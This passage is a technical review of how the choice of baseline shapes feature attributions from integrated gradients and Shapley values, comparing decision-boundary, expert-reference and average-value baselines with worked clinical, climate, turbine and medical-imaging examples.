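| Positive share | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The positive share is the most impressive result but the least informative. It is the sum of the positive attributions inside the box divided by the sum of the absolute values of all attributions there. For a linear model with positive f(x), using the nearest boundary point as the baseline makes every attribution positive, so the share is exactly 1 wherever the object is. BIG scores 0.87 because a real network isn't linear and the search for the nearest boundary point is only approximate. The plain gradient at the same boundary point, which omits the multiplication by distance that makes the signs agree, scores only 0.50. This suggests that the multiplication accounts for much of the gain. Wang and colleagues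 themselves say that the choice of reference point may explain the high figure.

Localization has a milder version of the same problem. It divides the number of positive pixels inside the box by the number of pixels in the box plus the number of positive pixels outside it. If the box covers half the picture and a method assigns scores at random, localization is 0.33 when half the scores are positive and 0.375 when 60% are. A gain from 0.34 to 0.38 could therefore come from having more positive pixels, without any improvement in where they are.

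The share of positive attribution inside the box doesn't have this weakness, since scattering more positive scores at random leaves it unchanged. On this measure, BIG scores 0.54 against 0.50 for ordinary integrated gradients, and trails SmoothGrad slightly. BIG's lead over ordinary integrated gradients is wider on a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, where BIG gets 0.74, ordinary integrated gradients 0.65 and SmoothGrad 0.62. These results are some evidence that BIG picks out the labelled object better, but much weaker evidence than the jump from 0.51 to 0.87 appears to be.

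The search also failed fairly often. For the standard ResNet50, the attacks found an input with a different label for only 72.1% of images. For the rest, the program used the last point of the first attack as the baseline, although the network still gave that point the original label. More than a quarter of the "boundary" baselines for this network may therefore not have reached the boundary.

BIG settles some disagreements between fixed baselines. Wang and colleagues show a photograph of a black dog and a white dog, which the network labels "Labrador retriever". Black and white baselines give conflicting results about which dog matters to the label, because each assigns more attribution to pixels unlike itself. BIG assigns more to the black dog, and a separate experiment with altered images supported that result.

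With more than two classes, the choice of which score to explain also matters. BIG explains the logit of the chosen class, which at the boundary equals another class's logit but isn't zero. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MFABA*, give an example in which an attack changes the scores of classes A, B and C from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55 to 0.5, 0.65 and 0.6. The label changes from C to B even though C's score rises. With the attacked input as the baseline, attributions for C's score would add up to −0.05 for the original image, which the network classifies as C.

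Zhu and colleagues recommend explaining the probability instead, and in their example C's probability does fall, from about 36% to 34%. This won't always work, because C's probability could rise from 40% to 45% while B's rises to 55%. Explaining the difference between the two leading scores is safer, because that difference is zero at their shared boundary by definition and positive whenever C is ahead.

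Zhu and colleagues' own method, MFABA, follows the attack's winding path instead of a straight line. They report that it gives more faithful attributions and runs much faster than earlier methods. However, *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024) identified biases in the scoring code released with both BIG and MFABA, so small differences between their scores are weak evidence that one method is better.

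### Informed Baseline Search

Morasso and colleagues define the optimal baseline as the point closest to the input that lies both on the decision boundary and within the data distribution. They require it to lie within the data distribution because training does little to shape a network's behaviour far from its data. Choosing the closest such point is meant to stop the path from crossing the boundary a second time. The path from a distant baseline can cross several boundary segments that face different ways, and the average slope then mixes them all.

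By that standard, a baseline well inside the other class is a mistake, though some researchers choose one deliberately. Sarpong and Commey mention this option for attributions that contrast one class with another. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline to explain why a model finds a tumour on a microscope slide. The paper recommends this partly because the attributions follow the model's decision boundaries more closely, even though the baseline isn't on one.

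To find points that meet the first two conditions, Morasso and colleagues use an algorithm called Informed Baseline Search:

1. Start from an input in the data, such as the patient, and compute the model's probability.
2. See which of the two classes is currently losing, and draw a random example of that class from the data.
3. Move towards the example. The fraction of the distance to cover is the gap between the probability and 50%, multiplied by a factor that can shrink as the search goes on.
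4. Repeat from the new point until the probability is close enough to 50%.

The patient with a score of 0.8 has a probability of 69%, so the first step covers 19% of the way to a patient who didn't need intensive care. If the second patient has a creatinine of 0.9 and a lactate of 1.0, the search moves to 1.305 and 2.62, where the probability is about 56%. The next step covers about 6% of the way to another random patient. Many such searches produce a collection of boundary points, and the user picks the one closest to the input.

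Morasso and colleagues prove that the search can stop only at the boundary, but it may never get there, because a factor that shrinks too quickly can shrink the steps towards zero first. Moving only towards real examples keeps the search among the data, though a point halfway between two groups of patients may not resemble anyone in either group.

All the tests used synthetic data: two datasets with two features, one with three, and a set of simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features were informative. In the two-feature cases, the search found the same boundary as SplineCAM, a program that computes boundaries exactly in two dimensions. This is good evidence that the search finds the boundary. The evidence that the resulting attributions are better is weak. It is mostly that they are positive when the baseline is close and mixed in sign when it is far away, which is an advantage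 only if the user wants positive attributions.

Morasso and colleagues read the slope and the distance separately because all-positive scores don't show the direction of an effect. Their example is the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. In a model that scores the disease, a small hippocampus has a negative slope, since more volume lowers the score, and a negative distance, since the patient has less volume than the baseline. The product is positive, so only the separate factors show that shrinkage is the problem. In a linear model, though, the distance is f(x)w_i/|w|², which is the weight multiplied by the same number for every feature, so it adds no information beyond the slope.

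### Are the scores always positive?

Morasso and colleagues' claim that the attributions are positive holds for a linear model with a positive score. For more complicated models, Montavon and colleagues make a narrower claim, that multiplying each feature's change from the nearest boundary point by its slope at that point never gives a negative product. The shortest route from the boundary to the input and the gradient at the boundary point are both at right angles to the boundary, so they point the same way. This also holds for a curved boundary, provided the function is smooth. But integrated gradients uses slopes from the whole path, and a slope can change sign past the boundary, so an attribution can still be negative.

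A small example is enough to break the claim. Let

h(u, v) = (u + v)e^(−v)

and take the input (2, 2). The exponential is never zero, so the boundary is the straight line u + v = 0, and the nearest point on it is (0, 0). Both slopes there equal 1, so slope times distance gives +2 for each feature. Along the path, however, the slope for v is e^(−v)(1 − u − v), which turns negative a quarter of the way to the input. Integrated gradients gives u an attribution of 1 − e^(−2) ≈ +0.86 and v an attribution of about −0.32. They add up to 0.54, the value of h at (2, 2), so completeness holds. The boundary is perfectly straight, the baseline is exactly the nearest point, and one score is still negative.

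Scores are guaranteed not to be negative only if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values to their actual values. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, prove that this condition is sufficient for both baseline Shapley values and integrated gradients. It is hard to check for a large network. An occasional negative score may even be welcome to people who use the nearest boundary point as the baseline, since it shows that a feature's effect reverses somewhere between the boundary and the input.

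### Units

Finding the nearest point on the decision boundary requires a way to compare changes in different features. In the intensive-care model, the distance measure counts a change of 1 mg/dL in creatinine as equal to a change of 1 mmol/L in lactate, which has no medical justification.

In the earlier example, switching creatinine from mg/dL to µmol/L cuts its attribution from 0.64 to about 0.0004 because the formula squares the weights. Creatinine's weight becomes 88.4 times smaller, so its squared weight becomes about 7,800 times smaller.

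Integrated gradients satisfies affine scale invariance, an axiom that Schut and colleagues also list. Converting a feature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, leaves its attribution unchanged as long as the baseline is converted too. A search for the nearest point on the decision boundary breaks this condition, because it returns a new point instead of converting the old one. Pixels in a photograph share one brightness scale, which may be why work on images seldom mentions the problem.

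The usual reply is to standardize the features first by measuring each in standard deviations. With the hospital's standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.8, the weights become 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The nearest boundary point is then half a standard deviation lower on both tests, at (1.20, 2.60), and each test gets an attribution of 0.40. This result no longer depends on the laboratory's units.

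The attributions do depend on whose standard deviations we use. If healthy people have standard deviations of 0.2 for creatinine and 0.5 for lactate, the attributions become 0.31 and 0.49. So standardizing replaces an arbitrary dependence on units with a dependence on a reference population. That is an improvement, because people can at least argue sensibly about which population is relevant. But the boundary was attractive partly because it seemed to come from the model alone.

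Someone who wants to know how to reverse a decision could instead scale each feature by how hard it is to change. For a loan applicant, the "nearest" point on the boundary would then show the easiest way to get approved. This gives distance a clear meaning, but it doesn't suit a feature like creatinine level, which nobody can adjust directly.

Izzo and colleagues' construction avoids the problem of units, because the 45th percentile of creatinine is the same level in mg/dL and µmol/L. The construction also gives every patient the same baseline, at least for a single-layer model, so two patients' attributions can be compared directly.

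### Many boundary points

Different constructions give different baseline points, even when every point is exactly on the boundary. The table shows five boundary points for the patient with a creatinine of 1.4 and a lactate of 3.0, with creatinine converted back to mg/dL. The last row is the boundary point found by a line search from the patient towards a healthy person with a creatinine of 0.9 and a lactate of 1.0.

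| Boundary point | c' | l' | Creatinine's attribution | Lactate's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest, creatinine in mg/dL | 1.08 | 2.84 | +0.64 | +0.16 |
| Nearest, creatinine in µmol/L | 1.40 | 2.20 | +0.0004 | +0.7996 |
| Nearest, in standard deviations | 1.20 | 2.60 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Same quantile for both tests | 1.55 | 1.90 | −0.30 | +1.10 |
| On the line to a healthy person | 1.27 | 2.47 | +0.27 | +0.53 |

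The attributions in each row add up to 0.8, but the rows have little else in common. Creatinine is the main reason for intensive care in the first row and a reason against it in the fourth.

In a linear model, the boundary by itself doesn't constrain the split. For any numbers a_1, …, a_n that add up to f(x), setting x'_i = x_i − a_i/w_i for every feature with a non-zero weight gives a baseline on the boundary whose attributions are exactly those numbers. The baseline (1.0, 3.0) gives creatinine the full 0.8, and (1.4, 2.2) gives it all to lactate. Both are believable blood results. More extreme splits need impossible values, so requiring a realistic baseline narrows the range of splits but still leaves a wide one.

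The threshold argument therefore fixes the total attribution but not how to divide it among the features, which requires a further principle, such as nearness or equal quantiles. The nearest point shows a doctor how the patient could most easily have ended up on the other side of the threshold. The equal-quantile point provides a comparison with a borderline case whose two results are equally ordinary for this hospital. Bach and colleagues suggest averaging when several roots are equally close, which is reasonable for a tie, but averaging the five rows above would blend answers to different questions.

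In large networks too, attributions can differ between baselines that give nearly equal outputs. Schut and colleagues explained a ResNet50's prediction of "toucan" for a photograph of the bird, using five baselines: black, white, the zero of the network's normalized inputs, random noise and a blurred copy of the photograph. The network gave "toucan" a probability below 0.5% on all five, yet the attribution maps looked different. None of these baselines was on a decision boundary.

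Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject starting from the output. They consider it almost impossible to work back from a desired output to an input, and they recommend using an all-zero image and accepting whatever output it gives. Their view of working back from an output is too pessimistic for classifiers. Wang and colleagues' attacks changed the label of 98.7% of images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and Informed Baseline Search reached the decision boundary on all four of its synthetic datasets.

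Cui and Fan raise a better objection with their main example, a network that finds objects in photographs. It produces a class score and the coordinates of a box around each object. An input that is neutral for the class score needn't be neutral for the coordinates, and it's hard to say what a neutral position for the box's left edge would be. The same difficulty arises for any model that estimates a quantity, such as next year's temperature, when nobody acts on a particular cut-off. Izzo and colleagues left such models to future work. Even where there is a cut-off, the user has to decide whether it belongs at 50% and whether the nearest point to it resembles the inputs the model was meant to handle.

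## The case for an expert-reference baseline

A network that estimates a temperature or a price has no decision threshold, but people still ask why its answer is so high. They usually mean high compared with what they consider normal. A doctor calls a lactate of 3.0 high because healthy people have about 1.0, and a climate scientist calls 2022 warm because the nineteenth century was cooler. Supporters of an expert-reference baseline think an explanation should use the comparison its reader already has in mind. The training data may not contain that comparison (a hospital's records, for example, mostly describe ill people), so someone who knows the domain has to supply it.

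Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) took this position in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT. The method compares each unit of a network with its value at a reference input, and passes the differences backwards to the features. Shrikumar and colleagues say that a good reference relies on domain knowledge, and suggest that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they use zeros, because zero is the background of their images. A DNA sequence is a string of four letters with no blank background, so they use either the typical frequencies of the letters or many shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the results over the copies. A shuffled copy has the same letters in the same amounts, so the attributions reflect what the order of the letters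 adds. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes attribution software, likewise says that choosing DeepLIFT's reference usually takes expert knowledge.

### Normal values and resting states

The simplest expert reference is a fixed normal value for each feature, like the creatinine of 0.9 in the intensive-care example. Engineers can do something similar for machines. In *XAI for transparent wind turbine power curve models*, Letzgus (2022) explains a network that predicts a wind turbine's power from the weather and from yaw misalignment, the angle by which the rotor points away from the wind. Earlier wind studies mostly used the mean of the training data as the baseline. Letzgus instead sets the misalignment to zero, because a healthy turbine faces the wind, and sets the weather to its average at the current wind speed.

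In a controlled experiment, Letzgus compared the attributions for misalignment with the power the turbine actually lost to it. Attributions made with the informed reference were clearly closer to that loss than those made with the mean or minimum of the training data. This is partly by construction, since the "true" loss is defined relative to a turbine that faces the wind. But the result still matters to an engineer who wants to know that loss in kilowatts, because the usual default gives the wrong value.

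Letzgus also compared two readings from the same turbine. The attributions indicated misalignment in February rather than September, although an engineer looking at a plot of power against wind speed would suspect the reverse. The turbine was misaligned in February, but good conditions made up for it, and the September reading was due to worse conditions alone.

The right reference can change with the task. *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models* (Letzgus and Müller, 2023) recommends using the lowest values in the training data as the reference when engineers want to check a whole model instead of one reading. The attributions then start from roughly zero power, like the power curves engineers normally read.

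For a living subject, the best reference may be the same subject at rest. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) recorded 54 people during seven activities, from sitting to running. They used a network that recognizes the activity from the heart's electrical signal with 98.5% accuracy. Their baseline is a recording made while the person sat. They reject a baseline of zeros because no heart produces such a signal, and because cardiologists look for departures from a resting recording.

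A resting recording can start at a different point in the heartbeat from the recording being explained. Comparing them directly would set a spike against a flat stretch and create large differences unrelated to exercise. Getnet and colleagues therefore shift the resting recording by up to one heartbeat. At each shift, they multiply the two recordings point by point and add up the products. They keep the shift whose sum is largest in absolute value.

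Attributions were highest around the P and T waves, the small bumps before and after the heartbeat's main spike, and lowest around the spike itself. Getnet and colleagues find this plausible because exercise changes the spike least. However, a spike that matches the resting baseline gets no attribution even if the network uses it. The result is therefore a reasonable answer to "what changed since rest?", but it isn't evidence that the network ignores the spike. They show how to build a resting baseline, but not that it works better than other baselines, which they didn't test.

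### Letting the user set the output

Sometimes a user knows which output to compare with but not which input. A seller might ask why an item is worth $1,200 when it usually sells for $1,000. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, argue that the user should state this reference output, ỹ, as part of the question. The method then explains

g(x) = f(x) − ỹ

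instead of f(x). In their example of an auction, two people bid 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. If the baseline is two bids of zero, the baseline Shapley values are 650 and 450, so both bidders get a large share of the credit. But suppose the seller would have kept the item for anything below 1,000. The seller then wants to know who supplied the extra 100. Against a baseline of two bids of 1,000, the first bidder gets 100 and the second gets 0.

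The reference output ỹ alone doesn't determine the attributions. Bids of 0 and 1,000 also produce a price of 1,000, and against that baseline the split is +150 and −50. Decision boundaries have the same problem, since many points lie on them. Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge that picking one input with output ỹ can bias the explanation. They suggest averaging over several such inputs, or replacing the output with max(0, f(x) − ỹ), which is still zero at the original baseline when ỹ lies between zero and the prediction.

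Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't take an explicit baseline input, so Letzgus and colleagues changed the network instead. They either retrained it to output g or rewrote its last layers so that it outputs g exactly. They tested both methods on five small datasets, measuring error against Shapley values. Compared with rescaling the old attributions, rewriting the layers lowered the error by more than 22% and retraining lowered it by 17%.

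Letzgus and colleagues explained the predictions of a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. For a 96-year-old, the whole face contributed when the reference age was 10, but mainly the area around the eyes did when it was 80. A baby's hat became more important as the reference age rose, and they suspect that the network treated it as white hair.

In their chemistry example, Letzgus and colleagues used a network that predicts the energy needed to pull a molecule apart. With a reference of zero, the atoms received much of the credit, and strong and weak bonds in paracetamol looked almost alike. They then used the average energy per atom in molecules that have only single bonds. With this reference, the double bond and the ring stood out, as a chemist would expect. But they had retrained the network to get this result, which changed its predictions somewhat. When they stretched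 one bond in another molecule, the old network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the new one 2.46. So some of the improvement may come from the new network rather than the reference. Rewriting the last layers avoids this problem because it leaves the predictions unchanged.

### A historical period: the climate experiment

Climate scientists can choose a whole input from the past or the future as the baseline, as Mamalakis and colleagues did for the temperature network described earlier. Their 80 simulations of 1850 to 2100 came from one climate model and differed in their natural variability. The network takes one simulation's map of 10,512 values for a given year and estimates that year's global temperature, averaged over all 80 simulations. They trained it on 70 simulations, and its average error on the other ten was 0.068°C.

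The table sets out all four explanations of the network's 15.4°C estimate for 2022.

| Baseline map | Network's output | Total attribution | Most important regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Almost 0°C | +15.4°C | 55°S to 55°N and parts of Antarctica, mostly positive |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean and northern Pacific, positive |
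| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean, with small values that are negative overall |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean and northern Pacific, negative |

Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline, and the baseline mattered far more here than the method.

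The comparisons with real periods also revealed details of the network's behavior that the zero baseline hid, because against a map of zeros the heat of the whole tropics obscures them. The high latitudes warmed strongly after 1850–1880, yet they contributed almost nothing. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be a reliable sign of global warming. In the eastern tropical Pacific, the simulated 2025 map differed greatly from the 2022 map because of a strong pattern from the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, a natural swing in ocean temperatures. The attributions there were small, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore this pattern.

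Mamalakis and colleagues go too far when they also describe the second comparison as showing which regions made 2022 warmer than 1850–1880. The Arctic's warming did raise the simulated planet's average temperature, and the attributions show only that the network hardly used that warming. An expert baseline can make an explanation relevant to a scientist's question, but the explanation is still about the network.

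### A healthy version of the same patient

A doctor looking at a scan that shows disease might like to compare it with a scan of the same patient without the disease. That scan usually doesn't exist, but a computer can generate an approximation. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, recommend using this generated scan as the baseline for medical images.

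The motivating cases are diseases in which something is missing. In esophageal manometry, a catheter measures pressure along the gullet while a patient swallows, and some disorders show up as absent pressure. The recorded values are then low and nearly match a zero baseline, so integrated gradients gives them little attribution. Similarly, a pneumothorax, which is air around a collapsed lung, can appear on a chest X-ray as a dark area with low pixel values.

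Geiger and colleagues therefore replace ordinary missingness with *semantic missingness*, which requires three things of a baseline:

1. The classifier finds almost no evidence of the disease in it.
2. It is a realistic input.
3. It is close to the patient's actual image.

Suppose a perfect healthy version x* existed, identical to the patient's image x except in the set S of diseased pixels. With x* as the baseline, integrated gradients would give every pixel outside S an attribution of zero, because it multiplies each pixel's attribution by x_i − x*_i, which is zero there. The attributions inside S would therefore add up to F(x) − F(x*). The same argument works for any baseline that matches the input outside some region, whatever the network has learned, so it can't show that the network bases its predictions on the disease.

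The second proposition covers imperfect healthy versions. For any baseline b,

‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; x*)‖ ≤ C × ‖b − x*‖

where C = (L/2)‖x − x*‖ + G. L limits how quickly the gradient can change, and G limits the slopes along the path. A baseline closer to x* therefore has a lower ceiling on its error. Its actual error may still be higher, since a large mistake in a pixel the network ignores costs nothing and a small one in an influential pixel can cost a lot.

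Geiger and colleagues tested the idea on data with a known right answer by pasting tumor-shaped objects into healthy brain scans and training a classifier to detect them. The untouched scan was then the perfect baseline. The attributions matched the pasted tumors best with the untouched scan as the baseline, less well with generated scans, and worst with all zeros.

They used two generators for real patients. One is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. The program adjusts those numbers until the classifier is 99% confident that the rebuilt image is normal. The other is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. The program adds noise to the patient's image, then removes it while steering towards the label "healthy", without using the classifier.

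The VAE search follows the three conditions loosely. For a two-class model, 99% confidence in "normal" means log-odds of about −4.6 for disease, so the baseline is well on the healthy side of a neutral score of zero. The search also has no penalty for moving away from the patient's image. It just starts from a reconstruction of that image and stops once it reaches 99% confidence.

Geiger and colleagues evaluated the baselines on 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain scans in which people had outlined the diseased area. The table gives the share of attribution that fell outside the outline, so lower is better.

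| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred image | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Random noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 50 training images, attributions averaged | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 healthy images, attributions averaged | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Mean of all healthy images | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Healthy version from the VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
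| Healthy version from the diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The generated versions do best overall. The comparison with other healthy images suggests that using healthy people isn't enough, because they also differ from the patient in anatomy unrelated to the disease. For brain scans, the mean healthy image was much worse than an all-zero (black) image, which happens to contrast well with tumors because they are mostly bright in these scans.

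The gains are modest on chest X-rays, where a simple blur slightly beats the VAE. The generated X-rays also weren't very similar to real healthy ones. Geiger and colleagues used features inside the classifier to measure how far groups of images were from real healthy images. On that measure, the VAE closed about 78% of the gap between diseased and healthy brain scans but only 7% for chest X-rays, where the diffusion model closed 17%. In every dataset, even the best baseline put at least 60% of the attribution outside the outline.

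A map can also agree with an outline without being faithful to the classifier. Geiger and colleagues took the attributions from the zero baseline and deleted everything outside the outline, which left a map with no "false" attributions. When they removed pixels from the images in the order of this map's scores, the classifier's confidence didn't consistently fall fastest, as it should have if the map had identified the pixels that mattered most. Either the classifier uses information outside the outline or the altered images disrupt its predictions, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. If the classifier does use information outside the outline, a map that looks cleaner to a doctor could describe the classifier less accurately.

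### Objections and replies

Experts can disagree about what is normal. If a second doctor prefers a normal creatinine of 1.1 to 0.9, the attribution for a patient with a creatinine of 1.4 falls from +1.0 to +0.6. For a patient at 1.0, it changes from +0.2 to −0.2. In this linear model, a disagreement of 0.2 always changes the attribution by 0.4, so the sign flips only when the attribution was already small. Larger disagreements tend to arise because people want different comparisons. One cardiologist may want to compare a patient with a healthy person, and another with the same patient last year. Shrikumar and colleagues already advised using several references in some cases, and anyone who knows the baseline can recompute the attributions with another. Using several baselines is harder for a hospital that has to show everyone the same explanation.

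Age and sex have no normal value. The usual solution is to copy the patient's own age and sex into the baseline, so that both get an attribution of zero. An auditor checking whether the model relies on sex would therefore need a different baseline.

A baseline made of separately normal values may also not match any real person. Laboratories commonly set a test's normal range to cover 95% of healthy people. If 20 tests were independent, only about 36% of healthy people would be in range on all of them, and a person exactly in the middle on every test would be very rare. The problem is worse for heart recordings, because choosing a typical voltage separately for each instant would blur together heartbeats that don't line up, and the result wouldn't look like a heartbeat. A complete recording from one person avoids this, which is a good reason to prefer Getnet and colleagues' resting baseline.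 If the recording comes from a stranger, though, that person's quirks affect the comparison. In Geiger and colleagues' brain scans, a baseline of one random healthy image put 75% of the attribution outside the outline, compared with 65% for a baseline of zeros.

An expert reference may lie outside the model's training data. If a hospital trained the intensive-care model only on its own patients, the score of −2.2 for a healthy person is an extrapolation. That may be harmless for a linear model, but a neural network could output almost anything for such an input. Completeness would still hold, but the attributions would add up to a meaningless difference. Mamalakis and colleagues avoid this problem because their training data cover 1850 to 2100, and Geiger and colleagues had healthy images to train on. A hospital without healthy records could use the average of a subgroup that its doctors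 choose, such as patients who recovered quickly. Generating healthy versions of its patients' records wouldn't help, because the generator needs healthy examples too.

Generated baselines can also be circular. The VAE search uses the classifier to determine what counts as healthy, then uses the result to explain the same classifier. It might find a small change that switches the classifier's prediction to healthy but leaves the disease in place. The gains don't depend on this circularity, because the diffusion model doesn't use the classifier and still put less attribution outside the outline than every standard baseline in all three datasets. The evidence that the VAE's images look healthy is weaker, because the distance measure uses the classifier's own features, and the search had just optimized the images against that classifier.

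The most serious worry is that an expert's choice of baseline can bias the explanation toward what the expert expects. Suppose a chest X-ray model computes the score s + 3t, where s is the amount of visible disease and t is 1 if the film carries a tag from the emergency ward. A patient with s = 1 and t = 1 scores 4. A doctor creates the baseline by retouching the film to remove the disease, but leaves the tag because it has no medical meaning. The disease then gets an attribution of 1 and the tag gets 0, so the model appears to rely only on the lung. If the baseline were a healthy film with no tag, the tag would get 3.

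Supporters reply that expert baselines don't always return what experts expect, as the baby's hat and the unimportant high latitudes show. They add that if the baseline alone determined the map, subtracting the healthy version from the patient's image would work as well as integrated gradients. Geiger and colleagues tried this subtraction, and between 87% and 97% of the difference fell outside the outline. The classifier's gradients therefore clearly had a large effect on the map.

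Checking the model's output at the baseline solves the problem with the retouched X-ray, which these replies leave open. The doctor considers the retouched film healthy, but it still scores 3, so it fails the first condition of semantic missingness and the doctor should look for a shortcut. A search guided by the classifier would have to remove the tag to reach 99% confidence, and the tag would then receive attribution. The diffusion model might also remove the tag if tags were rarer among the healthy films it was trained on, but it wouldn't have to. Because it is independent of the classifier, it avoids circularity, but the classifier may not score its baseline as healthy. Anyone who uses such a baseline should therefore report its score alongside the attributions.

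## The case for an average-value baseline

Supporters of an average-value baseline want a baseline that people can agree on. Two doctors may disagree about whether a normal creatinine is 0.9 or 1.1, but if they average the same hospital's records, they will both get 1.6. The average comes from data instead of opinion, and anyone with the data can check it. It also exists for features such as age, where no expert can name a normal value.

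The main argument for an average-value baseline is that it represents what someone would guess without knowing anything about the case. If a doctor has to guess a patient's creatinine before seeing any results, and the penalty is the square of the error, the best guess is the hospital's mean. Likewise, the best guess of the model's score for an unknown patient is the average score over all patients. Attributions that start from this guess explain why the patient's score differs from the doctor's expectation, so they show what sets the patient apart. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* applies the idea to missing features. We can assume that an unknown pixel follows the distribution of the data instead of assuming that it is zero.

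As the potassium example showed, the two procedures that share the name "average" can give different answers.

### One average input or many real ones

The simpler procedure takes the mean of every feature and uses the result, x̄, as a single baseline. The attributions then add up to f(x) − f(x̄). For the intensive-care patient, this baseline gives the attributions in the earlier table, −0.4 for creatinine and +1.0 for lactate.

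Standardizing the features makes a zero baseline equivalent to this mean input. The patient's creatinine of 1.4 becomes −0.5 and its weight becomes 0.8, so gradient-times-input also gives −0.4. Higgs and colleagues warn geoscientists about this hidden change of baseline.

The other procedure uses every data point in turn as the baseline and averages the attributions:

φ_i(x) = (1/|D|) Σ_{x' in D} φ_i(x; x')

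Here D is the set of baselines, |D| is their number, and φ_i(x; x') is feature i's attribution against the single baseline x'. When φ_i is the baseline Shapley value, Sundararajan and Najmi call this average *random-baseline Shapley*. We can also average earlier, by redefining v(S) as the model's average score when the features in S come from the patient and the rest come from a randomly drawn data point. This gives the same result because the Shapley formula is a weighted sum of values of v. The attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X')], the patient's score minus the average score. SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, works this way when the user supplies a sample of data as the reference.

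The two procedures differ in a small example. Let f = x_1x_2, and suppose half the data points are (1, 1) and half are (−1, −1). We want to explain the input (1, 1), where f = 1.

- The mean input is (0, 0), which scores 0. The total to explain is 1, and by symmetry each feature gets 0.5.
- Averaging over the data gives 0 and 0. Against (1, 1), nothing has changed, so both attributions are 0. Against (−1, −1), the score is also 1, so the total is 0, and by symmetry each feature again gets 0.

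Supporters of the average want to know what sets an input apart from the rest of the data. Here every data point scores 1, so nothing sets this input apart, and attributions of zero are correct. Using the mean input as the baseline gives a different answer because it means comparing the input with (0, 0), which never occurs in the data.

An attribution of zero can again hide effects that cancel. Switching x_1 from −1 to 1 lowers the score by 2 if we switch it first and raises it by 2 if we switch it second.

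For linear models, averaging attributions over many baselines always gives the same result as using the average input as a single baseline. For other models, Chen and colleagues prove that averaging over many baselines gives the Shapley values for a whole dataset, while a single average baseline generally doesn't. This corrects earlier work by two of them, Lundberg and Lee, who used the mean input as the baseline when they introduced Deep SHAP in 2017.

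Averaging over real data points also avoids the partly male, partly female average person, because every baseline in D is someone real.

### Expected gradients

Integrated gradients can use many baselines too, but the obvious method is slow. With 200 baselines and 200 points on each line, a single explanation takes 40,000 gradients. *Expected gradients*, a method from Erion and colleagues, exploits the fact that the integral along the line is itself an average. We can therefore combine the two averages into one:

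EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x'_i) × ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i]

The expectation runs over a baseline x' drawn from the data and a fraction α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To estimate it, draw k pairs and average the results:

EG_i(x) ≈ (1/k) Σ_j (x_i − x'^j_i) × ∂f(x'^j + α^j(x − x'^j))/∂x_i

Expected gradients needs only one gradient per draw, taken at a random point on the line from a random baseline to the input, but the resulting estimates are noisy. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* finds that with the same number of samples, expected gradients takes longer than integrated gradients to satisfy completeness.

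The potassium model from earlier, g = (k − 4)², illustrates the noise. The patient's potassium is 3, half the ward has 4.5 and half has 6.5, and the exact answer is −2.25. A single draw can give any value from −17.5 to +7, with a standard deviation of about 5.9. After 500 draws, the typical error is about 0.26, or 12% of the answer, and halving it takes four times as many draws.

Calculating exact Shapley values with ten features and 1,000 baselines takes about a million scores for one patient. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, note that people commonly use a single baseline to avoid keeping the whole training set in memory. Sampling a few hundred data points is usually a better compromise than using the mean input, because it still compares the patient with real cases and adds only noise that the user can measure.

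### Guessing one feature from another

Anyone who takes the argument about guessing seriously faces an awkward question. Once the doctor learns that a patient's lactate is very high, the best guess of the patient's creatinine probably changes too, because very ill patients tend to have high values of both. Random-baseline Shapley ignores this, and fills in creatinine from a randomly drawn patient whatever the lactate is. A consistent guesser would draw only from patients with a similar lactate. That means using the conditional expectation

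v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

which is the average score among data points that match the patient on the features in S. SHAP's inventors originally proposed this version.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that conditional-expectation Shapley can give credit to features the model doesn't use. In their example, nearly all data points are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and very rarely a point is (5, 5). The model squares the second feature and ignores the first. For the input (5, 5), the model's output is 25 and the average is about 2.5, so the features share 22.5. Knowing that either feature is 5 is enough to identify the rare point, so each feature gets 11.25. Random-baseline Shapley gives the first feature 0 and the second 22.5.

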